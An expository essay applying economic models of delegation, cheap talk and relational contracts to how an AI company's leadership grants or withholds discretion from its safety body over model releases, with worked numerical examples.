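# Earned Discretion: How Authority Grows and Shrinks in Repeated Delegation

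## Authority that can be taken back

In economics, delegation means that someone with the right to make a decision lets someone else make it. Owners delegate to managers, ministers to civil servants, and boards to committees, mainly because the person lower down knows details that they don't. Delegation is difficult because the two rarely want exactly the same thing, and because whoever delegated the decision can usually take it back. Economists have modelled this problem since the late 1970s, mostly with firms in mind. One branch studies long relationships, in which a boss may let a subordinate decide one year and overrule him the next.

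Companies that build AI models face a similar situation. Before each release, a company's leadership asks a safety body how widely to release the model. (A safety body here is any committee, team, institute or auditor that assesses whether a model is safe to train, deploy or release.) The body has tested the model, so it knows more about it than leadership does. It is also more cautious. Leadership can follow the advice or ignore it, and it faces the same choice at the next release. Economists did not build their models for this case, so applying their results to it is an interpretation that fits better at some points than at others.

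### Who wants what

Leadership is the principal, the party with the formal right to decide. The safety body is the agent, the better-informed party whose recommendation the principal may accept. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) gives the simplest way to write down their disagreement. In its example, the decision is the size of an investment, and managers always want to spend somewhat more than owners do. For the AI company, let the decision be a number y that measures how tightly the company restricts the release, from 0 (release to everybody) to 1 (no release). Let θ be the restriction that leadership would choose if it knew everything the body knows. The body would choose θ + b, where the constant b is its bias.

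If b is 0.1 and the test results put θ at 0.3, leadership wants a restriction of 0.3 and the body wants one of 0.4. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual restriction and the one it wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

The term "bias" does not imply that either side is right. People outside the company, who bear some of the risk, might well side with the body. But economists in this field nearly always use "optimal" to mean optimal for the principal, which in an AI company is its leadership.

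Discretion is the range of decisions the agent can make without the principal overruling it. A body that can impose any restriction up to 0.6 without being overruled has more discretion than one whose limit is 0.2.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what the organisation ends up doing. In the example, leadership has formal authority over every release, but its real authority depends on what it knows.

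In their model both parties put effort into learning about the possible projects, and each learns either everything or nothing. A principal who has learned the facts picks her own favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. A principal who has learned nothing approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because his favourite is, on average, better for her than no project, and one she picked blind might turn out very badly. Suppose leadership learns the facts about one release in five, and the body about nine in ten. The body's recommendation then settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the releases, although it has no right to decide any of them.

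Checking up on the agent reduces his effort, because the more likely the principal is to be informed, the less often his work makes a difference. A principal can therefore benefit from being too busy to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation gives the principal more agents than she can comfortably supervise, because being overloaded makes it believable that she will leave them alone.

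This rubber-stamping only partly carries over to AI releases. The uninformed principal in the model would rather do nothing than choose for herself, but an uninformed leadership with a finished AI model and a launch date can launch as planned instead of following the safety body's advice. Aghion and Tirole also find that time pressure raises the agent's real authority, since every week of checking delays the profit. That applies when the agent proposes to go ahead. A safety body often proposes to wait, and time pressure then reduces its authority.

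An outsider also can't easily see who holds real authority. Counting how often leadership overrules the body isn't enough because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, an agent who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

Aghion and Tirole think a principal can give away the formal right to make particular decisions, because a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can give the agent a right that the principal cannot revoke. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume the opposite. In their phrase, which Alonso and Matouschek quote, decision rights inside an organisation are "loaned, not owned", because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore sits only at the top, and any authority the boss delegates is informal.

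Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can still reverse the agent's decisions, but only with difficulty. A legislature can remove a president by impeachment, and shareholders can remove a board through a takeover, but neither does so over a small disagreement. A safety body's authority depends largely on how difficult it is to reverse its decisions. If leadership can lift a hold on a release only by amending a charter or explaining itself in public, the body has some protection even from a leadership that doesn't care about the relationship. If leadership can lift the hold with an email, the body's authority depends on leadership's willingness to keep its word.

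### One release, with and without a promise

Suppose first that there is only one release and that leadership promises nothing. The body reports, and leadership then does whatever it prefers given the report. Economists call this cheap talk, because the body can send any report without penalty and the report binds nobody. If leadership took reports at face value, a body that saw θ = 0.3 would report 0.4 to get the restriction it wants. Leadership would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so the body would report 0.5, and so on, until leadership could not rely on any precise number. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that the agent can in effect report only which segment of the scale the truth lies in. With b = 0.1 and all values of θ equally likely, there can be at most two segments, one below 0.3 and one above, and leadership responds with the midpoint of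 the reported segment, 0.15 or 0.65. (The break falls at 0.3 because a body at exactly that point wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints.) The upper segment is wider because a cautious body is less believable when it calls for tight restrictions than when it calls for light ones. Once b reaches 0.25, the body can convey no information.

Leadership can also bind itself beforehand. In the approach that Bengt Holmström introduced in his 1978 doctoral thesis, the principal chooses a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks from it. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, treats this approach as the foundation of the field. Delegating in this way amounts to asking the agent for information and promising in advance how to act on it, so it differs from cheap talk only in the promise. If leadership permits every decision, the body always picks θ + 0.1,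 which misses leadership's ideal by 0.1 and gives leadership an expected loss of 0.01. The expected loss is about 0.031 under cheap talk and about 0.083 if leadership ignores the body. Handing over the decision therefore leaves leadership with roughly a third of the loss it would have if it took advice and decided for itself. Letting the body choose freely only up to 0.9, a simple case of threshold delegation, reduces the loss slightly further, to about 0.009.

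Holmström proved that a best set exists but did not describe it. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) later did so in *Optimal delegation*, and found that the best set is a single unbroken range when the two parties' preferences are close enough. These calculations all assume that the principal knows how often each θ comes up. Leadership may not know this for a new kind of model, whose risks may differ from those of the last one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption and has the principal choose the rule that minimizes her worst-case loss relative to what she would have done with full information.

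Once the body has asked for 0.4, leadership can work out that θ is 0.3, which is now the value leadership wants. Leadership got this information by promising not to overrule the body, but the information gives it a reason to overrule. With one release and no court to enforce the promise, leadership would break it, the body would expect this, and both would be back at cheap talk.

### Many releases, and no money

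Repeated delegation gives leadership something to lose. A relational contract is an understanding that no court enforces. The parties keep it because they would lose more in future by breaking it than they would gain now. In Alonso and Matouschek's version, the contract specifies, for every possible history, what the agent reports, what the principal does with the report and what she believes on hearing it. The AI company's version might simply be "we don't ship over your objection unless the objection would stop the launch entirely".

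The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a party puts on the next period relative to this one. A benefit that arrives at every release from the next one onwards is worth today δ/(1 − δ) times its size, which is nine times at δ = 0.9 but only once at δ = 0.5. Alonso and Matouschek expect low values where firms often go out of business or change top managers. An AI company that is unsure of its next funding round would also have a low δ.

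The continuation payoff is what a party can expect from the rest of the relationship. For the safety body, just after a release, it is the value of the influence it expects to have over future releases. If the same body stays on, leadership can raise or lower that value based on what the body does today, and so use power as the reward.

Companies could use pay as a simpler reward, but economists leave it out partly because it does not work well in many settings. Aghion and Tirole give their agent a flat wage, on the grounds that he cannot bear any risk to his income or that no contract can measure what the principal gains. When they relax this and let him share in the profit, a large enough share makes him always recommend the principal's favourite project. That is a solution for a manager, but a safety body whose bonus rose with launch revenue would also come round to leadership's view,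 and people outside the company could no longer rely on its judgement being independent.

Alonso and Matouschek also rule out payments, then consider a principal who offers each agent a wage at the start of the period. Their results stay qualitatively the same, and threshold delegation becomes optimal in a wider range of cases. Because that wage does not depend on what the agent recommends, the extension is little guide to the effect of bonuses for good advice, which other economists have modelled separately.

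### Whose track record?

People often say that a safety body must build a track record before a company will trust it with more power. In economic models of delegation, "track record" could mean the principal's record of keeping promises, the agent's record of choices, or evidence about what kind of agent it is, depending on the model.

In *Relational Delegation*, only the principal has a track record. A new agent arrives every period, with the same bias as the last one, and leaves once the decision is made, so no agent has a past to judge or a future that anybody could reward. Each newcomer can see how the principal treated earlier recommendations. If she broke her word, later agents stop believing her and everyone falls back on cheap talk. Aghion and Tirole sketch a similar idea, in which a patient boss who deals with enough subordinates gets a reputation for overruling them only when their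 proposals would lose her money. On this reading, the arrangement can hold even if the safety body's staff turns over completely between releases, as long as the newcomers know what leadership did with the last objection.

When the agent stays, the principal may also make his future discretion depend on his current decision, even if she knows his preferences perfectly and learns nothing new about him from what he does. Alonso and Matouschek discuss a related case, the British civil servant who outlasts successive governments. They remark informally that if he is patient enough, he does best to tell each government everything and let it choose, because shading his advice would destroy information that is worth more to him than the control he would gain. They leave the full analysis for later.

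Evidence about the agent's type is closest to what people usually mean by a track record. Leadership does not know how cautious or competent the body is, and tries to find out from its past verdicts. *Relational Delegation* has no such learning, because everybody knows b from the start. When the agent's type is unknown, learning it faster does not always help the principal. Aghion and Tirole describe a model by Jacques Crémer in which an employee works hard to look able, and more accurate monitoring gives him less reason to try.

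Suppose the body holds a model back, and six months later the company releases it and nothing goes wrong. Someone judging leadership's promises would care most that leadership respected the hold, and the body can expect to speak freely next time. If leadership ties discretion to past choices, the hold may reduce the body's future say, even though both sides always knew the body was the more cautious of the two. If leadership was already unsure about the body, it may conclude that the body is more timid than it had hoped, or worse at interpreting its own tests.

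## Why a principal keeps a promise not to overrule

Leadership will keep its promise not to overrule the safety body if breaking it would lose leadership more at later releases than it would gain at this one. Alonso and Matouschek write this comparison as a single inequality and use it to derive how much discretion a principal can credibly promise, and in what form. In their model, only the principal has a track record, and the agent's discretion stays the same from one period to the next.

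### What it costs to break the promise

Each period starts with a new value of θ between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the earlier ones. The principal's payoff from a decision y is −(y − θ)² and the agent's is −(y − θ − b)², the negatives of the earlier squared losses. The principal stays permanently, while agents are replaced over time, and each new agent knows every earlier θ, recommendation and decision.

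Suppose the principal has promised to choose y after a certain recommendation, but having heard it she would now prefer ŷ. Call the distance between the two Δy. With squared losses, switching from y to ŷ gains her exactly Δy². (This is true even if the recommendation tells her only roughly where θ lies, because her remaining uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected loss from either decision.) If she switches, later agents stop trusting her, and from then on she gets only the cheap-talk payoff. She therefore keeps her promise as long as

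Δy² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (her expected payoff per period under the promise − her expected payoff per period under cheap talk).

The inequality has to hold for every recommendation the agent might make, so the most tempting one determines whether anybody believes the promise.

The largest Δy that the principal can resist is her relational capital, q. Alonso and Matouschek first find the best promise for each given q and then look for the δ that would produce that q. (Their 2004 draft sets the right-hand side equal to q here, but its constraint, Δy² ≤ q², implies q².) Their 2007 article follows the same order, taking commitment power as given and then deriving it from repetition.

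Discretion stays constant because the principal has no way to reward or punish an agent who is about to leave. If events led to an arrangement worse for her than the original, she could go back to the original. That would raise her payoff and give her more to lose by breaking her promise. Alonso and Matouschek use a similar argument to prove that there is always an optimal contract that is the same in every period.

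Trust does not build up in this model. The first agent gets as much discretion as the hundredth, and a principal who has kept her word ninety-nine times offers no more discretion than a new principal with the same δ. Her record matters only because a single breach would ruin it. Authority can rise and fall with an agent's own choices only if the same agent stays from one period to the next.

The threat also works only if newcomers can see both the recommendation and the decision. If a company's leadership overrules its safety body in private, and the people involved leave without being able to talk about it, the next team won't know that leadership broke its promise, so breaking it has no later consequences.

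### Free choice up to a limit

Take b = 0.1 again, with all values of θ equally likely. Under cheap talk, leadership imposes a restriction of either 0.15 or 0.65, and its expected loss is 0.0308. Now suppose leadership lets the body choose any restriction up to 0.65.

For models with θ under 0.3, leadership does slightly worse than before because it now over-restricts each by 0.1, and 0.15 was a little closer on average. For θ between 0.3 and 0.55, it does much better because it no longer imposes 0.65 on a model that needed 0.4. Overall, the expected loss falls to 0.0201. Alonso and Matouschek use this kind of comparison to explain threshold delegation: if the principal gives way on small requests, the agent has less reason to exaggerate them into large ones.

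Leadership can do better still by moving the limit. The best limit is the restriction that leadership would choose if it knew only that the body had hit the limit. If the body chooses freely for θ up to a, the limit is a + 0.1, and leadership would choose the average θ above a, which is (1 + a)/2. The two are equal at a = 0.8, so the best limit is 0.9. Leadership then loses 0.0080 from the body's overshoot of 0.1 in 80% of releases and 0.0007 from the remaining releases, for a total loss of 0.0087.

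Below the limit, leadership could always gain b² = 0.01 by overruling. At the limit it has no reason to overrule, because 0.9 is already its best guess. The promise therefore requires relational capital of exactly b. A principal with ten times as much would offer the same limit, so being more trustworthy beyond that point doesn't lead her to delegate more.

The vague report at the top of the scale gives leadership less information, but a principal who knows less also has less reason to break her word. In *Relational communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2021) study a repeated relationship in which the two sides can make voluntary payments. They find that when the decision-maker responds strongly to information, the best arrangement lumps together the states in which she would be most tempted to defect.

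With a limit of 0.9, the safety body restricts most models slightly more than leadership wants and the most dangerous ones slightly less. A restriction of 1 means no release, so the safety body can demand heavy restrictions but can't stop a launch. Its discretion stops at 0.9 because, as under cheap talk, its most alarming reports are the hardest to believe.

I would be cautious about applying that prediction to real companies because it assumes squared losses, under which the gap between 0.9 and 1 is no more serious than the gap between 0.2 and 0.3. If a company's leaders saw releasing an unreleasable model as a different kind of mistake, their loss function would be different, and the limit could change.

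### When the agent gets no say

Whether threshold delegation is worthwhile depends on how likely the principal thinks each state θ is. Let F(θ) be the probability that the state is θ or lower, and f(θ) its density. Alonso and Matouschek show that threshold delegation is the best promise if q is at least b and F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises over the whole range of θ. If the sum falls over the whole range, centralization is best, and the principal ignores the agent and acts on her prior beliefs.

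The sum falls only where the density drops steeply, by more than about 63% over a distance of b. An exponential distribution, with most values near zero and a thin tail, shows why a steep drop matters. Its scale parameter β is roughly its mean if little of the tail lies beyond 1. The average θ above any point is about β higher than that point, while an agent at that point wants to go b higher. If b is larger than β, the agent's bias always outweighs the value of his information.

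Suppose b is 0.1 and β is 0.05, so leadership thinks most models need very little restriction. If it imposes 0.05 on every model without listening to anyone, its expected loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.01 if it lets the body decide. No amount of relational capital changes this, because a principal who acts on her own beliefs has made no promise to break.

On this reading, a safety body gets the least discretion when leadership thinks dangerous models are rare, whether or not they are. Alonso and Matouschek predict more threshold delegation in booming markets, where projects that deserve a large investment are common. The equivalent for AI would be a period when many models need tight restrictions and leadership knows it.

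Greater uncertainty about θ doesn't reliably help the agent. It makes his information more valuable, but it also changes the shape of the distribution. Alonso and Matouschek find that the limit can move either way or that the principal can switch to centralization.

### Caps and floors

The managers in the original model want to invest too much, so threshold delegation caps what they can spend. If y measures how widely the company releases a model, a safety body seems to have the opposite bias, since its ideal release is θ − b, narrower than leadership's. Alonso and Matouschek note that their analysis adapts easily to a negative bias.

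Reversing the scale turns the cap into a floor. With b = 0.1, the body can narrow the release to a breadth of 0.1, and leadership refuses to go any lower. This is equivalent to a cap of 0.9 on restrictions, because breadth is 1 minus restriction. The condition on the distribution also reverses, so threshold delegation now requires F(θ) − b·f(θ) to rise over the whole range, where F and f describe the ideal breadth of release.

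### A short menu

To make the agent report θ exactly over any part of the range, the principal has to give him θ + b there, which means resisting a temptation of b². A principal with q below b can't do that. She can at best offer a menu of separate options, and she may have to ignore the agent altogether.

Alonso and Matouschek give the example of a dean who lets a department make two junior job offers or one senior offer, but never three junior offers, even in a year with unusually good junior candidates. A dean with more relational capital would set a budget and let the department spend it as it liked.

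Suppose leadership's δ is only 0.2. Leadership can't credibly offer the safety body free choice up to 0.9, but it can offer a choice of three restrictions: 0.12, 0.35 and 0.78. Each is 0.05 tighter than leadership would want after hearing which one the body picked, so overruling would gain leadership 0.0025. The menu's expected loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk. At this δ, the discounted future benefit of keeping the promise is a quarter of the difference, or 0.0031. This exceeds the gain from overruling, so leadership keeps its promise.

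When q is small and all values of θ are equally likely, the agent conveys exactly as much information as an agent with a bias of b − q would under cheap talk. In this example, if leadership moves halfway towards the body's view, it gets reports as informative as those from a body half as cautious.

Alonso and Matouschek derive a testable prediction from this. Firms with impatient top managers (a low δ) should make investments in a few standard sizes, while more patient firms should make investments of many different sizes. If a safety body only chooses between a few standard packages of restrictions, that would be consistent with a weak commitment by leadership not to overrule it, although a company might also standardise its packages for convenience.

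### Giving the right away

Under complete delegation the principal always does what the agent recommends. Alonso and Matouschek prove that this is never the best promise. In the running example, leadership would have to impose up to 1.1, more than it could want for any model. A limit of 0.9 reduces the expected loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087, and the largest temptation is 0.01 in both cases. Any principal who could keep the unlimited promise could therefore keep the limited one, and would prefer it. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that complete delegation often beats cheap talk. The two results are compatible because Dessein did not let the principal set limits.

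Outsourcing means transferring the formal right to decide to the agent. The agent then always picks his own ideal, as under complete delegation, but the principal no longer needs to keep a promise. With b = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.0100 whatever δ is. This is smaller than the loss under the three-option menu at δ = 0.2, but larger than the loss under threshold delegation at δ = 0.9. More generally, Alonso and Matouschek state in the 2007 article that outsourcing can be optimal only if the principal's commitment power is sufficiently small.

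Weak commitment isn't enough by itself. At b = 0.3, leadership would lose 0.0900 by outsourcing, more than the 0.0833 it would lose by ignoring the body.

If Baker, Gibbons and Murphy are right that a firm can only lend decision rights internally, outsourcing a decision has to mean giving it to somebody outside the company. Aghion and Tirole hold that a charter or a law can give away the right to particular decisions, which would allow a better arrangement. A charter that gave the body an irrevocable right to impose restrictions up to 0.9 would achieve the 0.0087 of threshold delegation even if the leadership were impatient.

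### How patient leadership has to be

With b = 0.1, threshold delegation saves leadership 0.0222 per release compared with cheap talk, and the temptation is 0.0100. The promise holds if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.45, which means a δ of at least about 0.31. The same calculation for other biases, with all values of θ equally likely, gives these figures:

| Bias b | Limit on restriction | Loss under cheap talk | Loss under outsourcing | Loss under threshold delegation | Lowest δ that supports the threshold |
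|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.75 |

A body that is closer to leadership's view gets a higher limit, and leadership needs less patience to respect that limit. A smaller bias reduces the temptation to overrule, but it also makes cheap talk work better, so leadership may lose less if the body stops trusting it. When b falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the temptation falls to a sixteenth, from 0.0400 to 0.0025, while the loss from going back to cheap talk falls only from 0.0315 to 0.0136 per release. Alonso and Matouschek prove that, for any smooth distribution, threshold delegation is optimal once the bias is small enough.

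In this model, the surest way for a safety body to gain discretion is to share leadership's goals, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants that body to be independent.

### One release that matters more than the others

Alonso and Matouschek give every decision the same stakes. The calculation that follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

Suppose one release carries s times the usual stakes, and later releases go back to normal. With b = 0.1, leadership gains s × 0.01 by overruling the body on that release, while its future loss from doing so does not change. At δ = 0.9 that loss is 9 × 0.0222, or about 0.20, so leadership keeps its promise up to s ≈ 20. At δ = 0.5 the loss is only 0.0222, and leadership breaks its promise once the stakes exceed about 2.2 times the usual level.

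A leadership can act as if its δ were 0.5 without being especially impatient. If its δ is 0.9 but it sees a 45% chance that a new chief executive or a reorganisation will end the arrangement before the next release, its effective δ is about 0.5.

At forty times the usual stakes and δ = 0.9, leadership can still promise to move 0.07 towards the body's view. That is less than b, so only a menu is credible for that release. If everybody can see beforehand that the release is exceptional, leadership can openly exempt it and keep its promise on ordinary ones. But if the stakes become clear only after the body has made its recommendation, perhaps because a competitor has just launched, leadership has a reason to break a promise it intended to keep.

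Steadily rising stakes, by contrast, make the promise easier to keep. If each release matters 5% more than the last, later releases count for more relative to the current one, and at δ = 0.9 the principal keeps the promise even through a one-off jump in stakes to about 38 times the current level. A company that expects its most important models to come later has more reason to keep its promise now than one that thinks its next model will decide everything.

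### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

These figures assume that a breach ends trust forever. Alonso and Matouschek say the exact punishment does not change their results qualitatively, but its length matters a great deal when the stakes are high. Both sides would gain by restoring trust. In the running example, the body's own expected loss is 0.0408 under cheap talk and 0.0027 under threshold delegation, so a new head of safety would have good reason to accept an apology and start again.

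If everyone expects trust to return after one bad release, then at δ = 0.9 overruling reduces leadership's future payoff by only 0.0200. That is still more than the 0.0100 leadership ordinarily gains by overruling, but the promise now fails when a release has more than about twice the usual stakes, whereas before it held up to twenty times.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines this problem in a related repeated game. It considers only "weakly renegotiation-proof" equilibria, which exclude threats that both sides would rather drop so they can carry on as before. In every such equilibrium, the payoffs stay at least some fixed distance from those in the best equilibrium for the receiver of the advice. The result doesn't transfer directly, because the paper's main example of an excluded threat is to punish an adviser for misleading the receiver, whereas here the principal might cheat.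 But the incentive to forgive is similar in both cases.

### When leadership does not know the odds

The choice between threshold delegation and centralization depended on how common leadership thinks dangerous models are. If leadership has no basis for an estimate, it can minimize its worst-case loss instead, as in *Delegation without Priors*. *Delegation without Priors* uses the same payoffs, but it covers a single decision and assumes the principal can bind herself to whatever rule she picks.

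If the principal has to pick a fixed rule, she should let the agent choose anything between 0 and 1 when b is at most 0.5, and otherwise impose 0.5. Any rule that responds to the agent's information gives her a loss of at least b² at some θ, and her loss under free choice never exceeds b². If she imposes 0.5, her loss is at most 0.25, which occurs when θ is 0 or 1.

With b = 0.1, a leadership that believes dangerous models are rare may ignore the safety body completely, while one that does not know how common they are should let the same body decide. Leadership can keep the limit of 0.9 from threshold delegation without increasing its worst-case loss, which is 0.01 both with the limit and under free choice.

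The principal can reduce the worst case further by choosing the rule at random. For example, at b = 0.5 she could impose 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose between 0.5 and 1. The fixed decision limits the loss when θ is low and the agent's choice limits it when θ is high, so the worst-case expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

The best random rule always offers a default decision, excludes a range just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range in which the agent can choose freely. At b = 0.5, the default is about 0.41, the agent can never choose anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and the worst case falls to about 0.17. Without the gap, even an agent who saw θ = 0 would choose something slightly above the default. At b = 0.1, the gap almost vanishes and randomizing improves the worst case by only about 0.01%, so randomizing is worthwhile only when the principal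 and agent disagree a lot.

The principal can run the same rule as an approval process. She announces the lowest decision available above the gap, and the agent either accepts the default or asks for more. If he asks, a lottery determines whether he may choose within the permitted range. In an AI company, there would be a standard set of restrictions, which the safety body could ask to exceed, but only by a substantial amount.

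A lottery would be hard to sustain through reputation alone. Unless the draw were held in public, when leadership turned down a request, the body couldn't tell whether it had lost the draw or leadership had refused.

The principal may also know only an upper limit on the agent's bias, b. *Delegation without Priors* shows that she should then use the rule designed for that limit. Leadership would treat the body as if it were as cautious as it could be, and would not need to learn anything about it first.

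None of this removes the need for a credible promise. In a repeated relationship, a leadership without a prior would still know that overruling the body at an ordinary release gains it at most b². But the inequality compares that gain with an expected future loss, which the leadership could not calculate without probabilities.

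## How an agent's choices raise or lower its authority

A principal who works with the same agent repeatedly can reward him with more discretion later or punish him with less. In *Relational Delegation*, each agent left after one decision, so the principal could do neither, and discretion stayed constant. In *Power Dynamics in Organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017), the same agent stays indefinitely. His authority rises or falls with each choice he makes until it settles permanently, usually at complete freedom or at very little.

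*The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014), an early draft of the same project, describes this as paying employees "with control rather than cash".

### Three projects and one secret

In each period the agent recommends a project and the principal decides whether to accept it. The principal's favourite project gives her a payoff of B and the agent b. The agent's favourite gives her b and him B. A default project gives both of them zero. Since B > b > 0, both prefer either favourite to the default, and they disagree only about which favourite to do.

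The agent's favourite project is always available, while the principal's is available with probability p in each period, regardless of what happened before, and only the agent knows when it is. The principal sees what he recommends, but when he recommends his own favourite, she can't tell whether hers was unavailable or he passed it over. After she chooses a project, both decide whether to put effort into it, and it fails unless both do.

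Suppose that at an AI company, leadership's favourite is a broad release on schedule, and the safety body's favourite is a slower release with tight restrictions. The default is to keep selling the old model. A broad release is "available" when the new model is safe enough for one. Only the safety body's tests can show whether it is, and the body would prefer tight restrictions even then. Let p be 0.4, so that four models in ten are safe enough for a broad release, and let B be 1.5 and b be 1.

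Li and colleagues also assume that b is larger than pB. In the example, b is 1 and pB is 0.6, so leadership would rather accept the body's favourite at every release than get its own favourite at 40% of releases and nothing at the rest.

### Four regimes

The parties can share the decision in four ways. The payoffs below are averages per period.

| Regime | What the agent recommends | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
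|---|---|---|---|
| Centralization | Always the default | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted empowerment | The principal's favourite when available, otherwise the default | pB = 0.6 | pb = 0.4 |
| Cooperative empowerment | The principal's favourite when available, otherwise his own | pB + (1 − p)b = 1.2 | pb + (1 − p)B = 1.3 |
| Unrestricted empowerment | Always his own favourite | b = 1.0 | B = 1.5 |

The principal accepts the agent's recommendation in all four regimes, so an outsider would again learn nothing from counting refusals. The regimes differ in what the agent can recommend without being refused.

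Cooperative empowerment is the best regime for the principal, but the agent must give up B − b, or 0.5, whenever her favourite is available, so he needs a reason to cooperate. Restricted empowerment works without any promise about the future. If the agent recommends his own favourite, both parties withhold their effort and he gets nothing, so he is happy to recommend hers and collect b.

### How a choice changes the agent's promised power

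The agent's continuation payoff, u, measures how much power the principal has promised him in this model. Li and colleagues express it as an average per period, with a weight of 1 − δ on the current period and δ on everything after it, so an agent with permanent freedom has u = B = 1.5.

Suppose the parties are in cooperative empowerment and the principal's favourite is available. If the agent recommends it, he gets b now and a promise of u_h from the next period onwards, which together are worth (1 − δ)b + δu_h to him. If he recommends his own favourite, he gets B now and a promise of u_l, which together are worth (1 − δ)B + δu_l. He recommends the principal's favourite only if the first sum is at least as large as the second.

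The principal could make the gap between u_h and u_l bigger than necessary. But a bigger gap makes the agent's future more variable, and Li, Matouschek and Powell's *Online Appendix* shows that extra variability never helps the principal and may hurt her. She can therefore choose the smallest gap that works, at which the two sums are equal. She also has to deliver the u she promised earlier, which means that p times the first sum plus 1 − p times the second must come to u. Since the sums are equal, each of them equals u. Rearranging gives the updating rule:

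- after the principal's favourite, u rises to u_h = (u − (1 − δ)b)/δ
- after the agent's favourite, u falls to u_l = (u − (1 − δ)B)/δ

The rule works like a bank account. In each period the agent withdraws 1 − δ times what he gets from the project, and the remaining balance grows by a factor of 1/δ, which is about 11% interest at δ = 0.9. The balance grows when he chooses the principal's favourite project, because the withdrawal is small, and shrinks when he chooses his own favourite, because the withdrawal is large.

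### Six good releases or seven bad ones

With δ = 0.9, the balance is (u − 0.1)/0.9 after a favourable choice (the principal's favourite) and (u − 0.15)/0.9 after an unfavourable one (the agent's own favourite). The example here starts from a balance of 1.25, an illustrative figure halfway between 1 and 1.5.

| Choices in a row | u if all are favourable | u if all are unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
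| 1 | 1.278 | 1.222 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.191 |
| 3 | 1.343 | 1.157 |
| 4 | 1.381 | 1.119 |
| 5 | 1.423 | 1.077 |
| 6 | 1.470 | 1.030 |
| 7 | | 0.977 |

The updating rule can't apply indefinitely, because no agent can get more than 1.5. It works up to a balance of (1 − δ)b + δB, or 1.45, from which one more favourable choice takes the agent to exactly 1.5. Six favourable choices in a row take him past this cutoff. A lottery that both parties can observe then either gives him permanent freedom or returns him to 1.45. His chance of freedom is set at 41% so that the lottery is worth the 1.470 he was owed. If he loses, one more favourable choice guarantees his freedom.

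The lower cutoff is at least b and at most the larger of b and (1 − δ)B + δpb. Here b is 1 and the second expression is 0.51, so the cutoff is exactly 1. Seven unfavourable choices in a row take the agent below the cutoff. He then faces another lottery, between permanent restriction, worth 0.4 to him, and a return to 1. At 0.977, his chance of restriction is about 4%.

An agent whose balance returns to 1 can never raise it above 1 again. A favourable choice leaves it unchanged, because (1 − 0.1)/0.9 is 1. An unfavourable one lowers it to 0.944 and puts him into another lottery, this time with a 9% chance of restriction. On average, he loses his discretion after another 18 periods, even though he makes cooperative choices throughout.

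### Where the relationship ends

Li and colleagues state their results as two propositions. In Proposition 1, the best contract for the principal starts with cooperative empowerment, at a balance between the two cutoffs. While that regime lasts, the agent's balance follows the updating rule. The other three regimes are permanent. An agent whose balance is 0 stays under centralization, one at pb stays under restricted empowerment, and one at B keeps complete freedom.

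Cooperative empowerment ends with probability one (Proposition 2). It lasts for a random number of periods, and then one of the permanent regimes replaces it. That regime can be unrestricted or restricted empowerment. Centralization is possible only for some parameter values.

The agent never ends up under centralization if B/b is less than (1 − δp)/(1 − δ). Under this condition, an unfavourable choice at a balance of b still leaves his balance above pb, the value of restricted empowerment, so it can't fall below that value. In the example, B/b is 1.5 and the threshold is 6.4, so the body will never lose its say completely.

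All three endings are possible if (1 − δ)b + δB is less than (1 − δ)B + δpb. A single unfavourable choice then takes the agent below pb from anywhere in the cooperative range. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.3, one unfavourable choice takes him from 1.15, the top of that range, to 0.33. A lottery then imposes centralization with probability one in six and restricted empowerment otherwise. An impatient agent cares little about the future, so the principal has to threaten him with a much larger loss of power to offset the same temptation.

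Early choices have the most influence on which ending the agent gets. At δ = 0.9, any difference in the balance grows by 11% a period, so the first choice counts about 2.6 times as much as the tenth. In the 2014 draft, Li and colleagues use this to explain why similar firms may organise themselves differently for decades and perform differently as a result. Two AI companies with the same payoffs and equally good safety bodies could also diverge because the first few models happened to be safe at one company and not at the other. One safety body could end up always getting its way, while the other could only approve broad releases or stop them.

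### Why the principal accepts a worse future

The principal earns 1.2 per period at the start, and later either 1.0 or 0.6 per period forever. She foresees this decline but accepts it because the alternatives are worse for her and the lower earnings come late.

With a starting balance of 1.25, her payoff averages about 1.16 a period over the whole relationship, with later periods discounted. (This figure and the odds below follow from Li and colleagues' formulas, though the example isn't theirs.) She would get 1.0 if she gave the agent complete freedom from the first day, and 0.6 if she restricted him from the first day. The best starting balance in this example is about 1.29, but it is only slightly better for her than 1.25.

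If the principal could see which projects were available, she would do better still. Li and colleagues show in a benchmark that a sufficiently patient pair could then stay in the cooperative regime forever. The principal threatens to end the relationship if the agent ever passes over her favourite project, so he never does. In the example, she would earn 1.2 in every period. The agent's private knowledge therefore lowers her payoff by about 0.04 a period and causes all the changes in his authority.

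The principal can't avoid the endings by resetting the balance to 1.25 whenever it drifts too far. If the agent expected a reset, he would lose nothing by making an unfavourable choice, so he would always recommend his own favourite.

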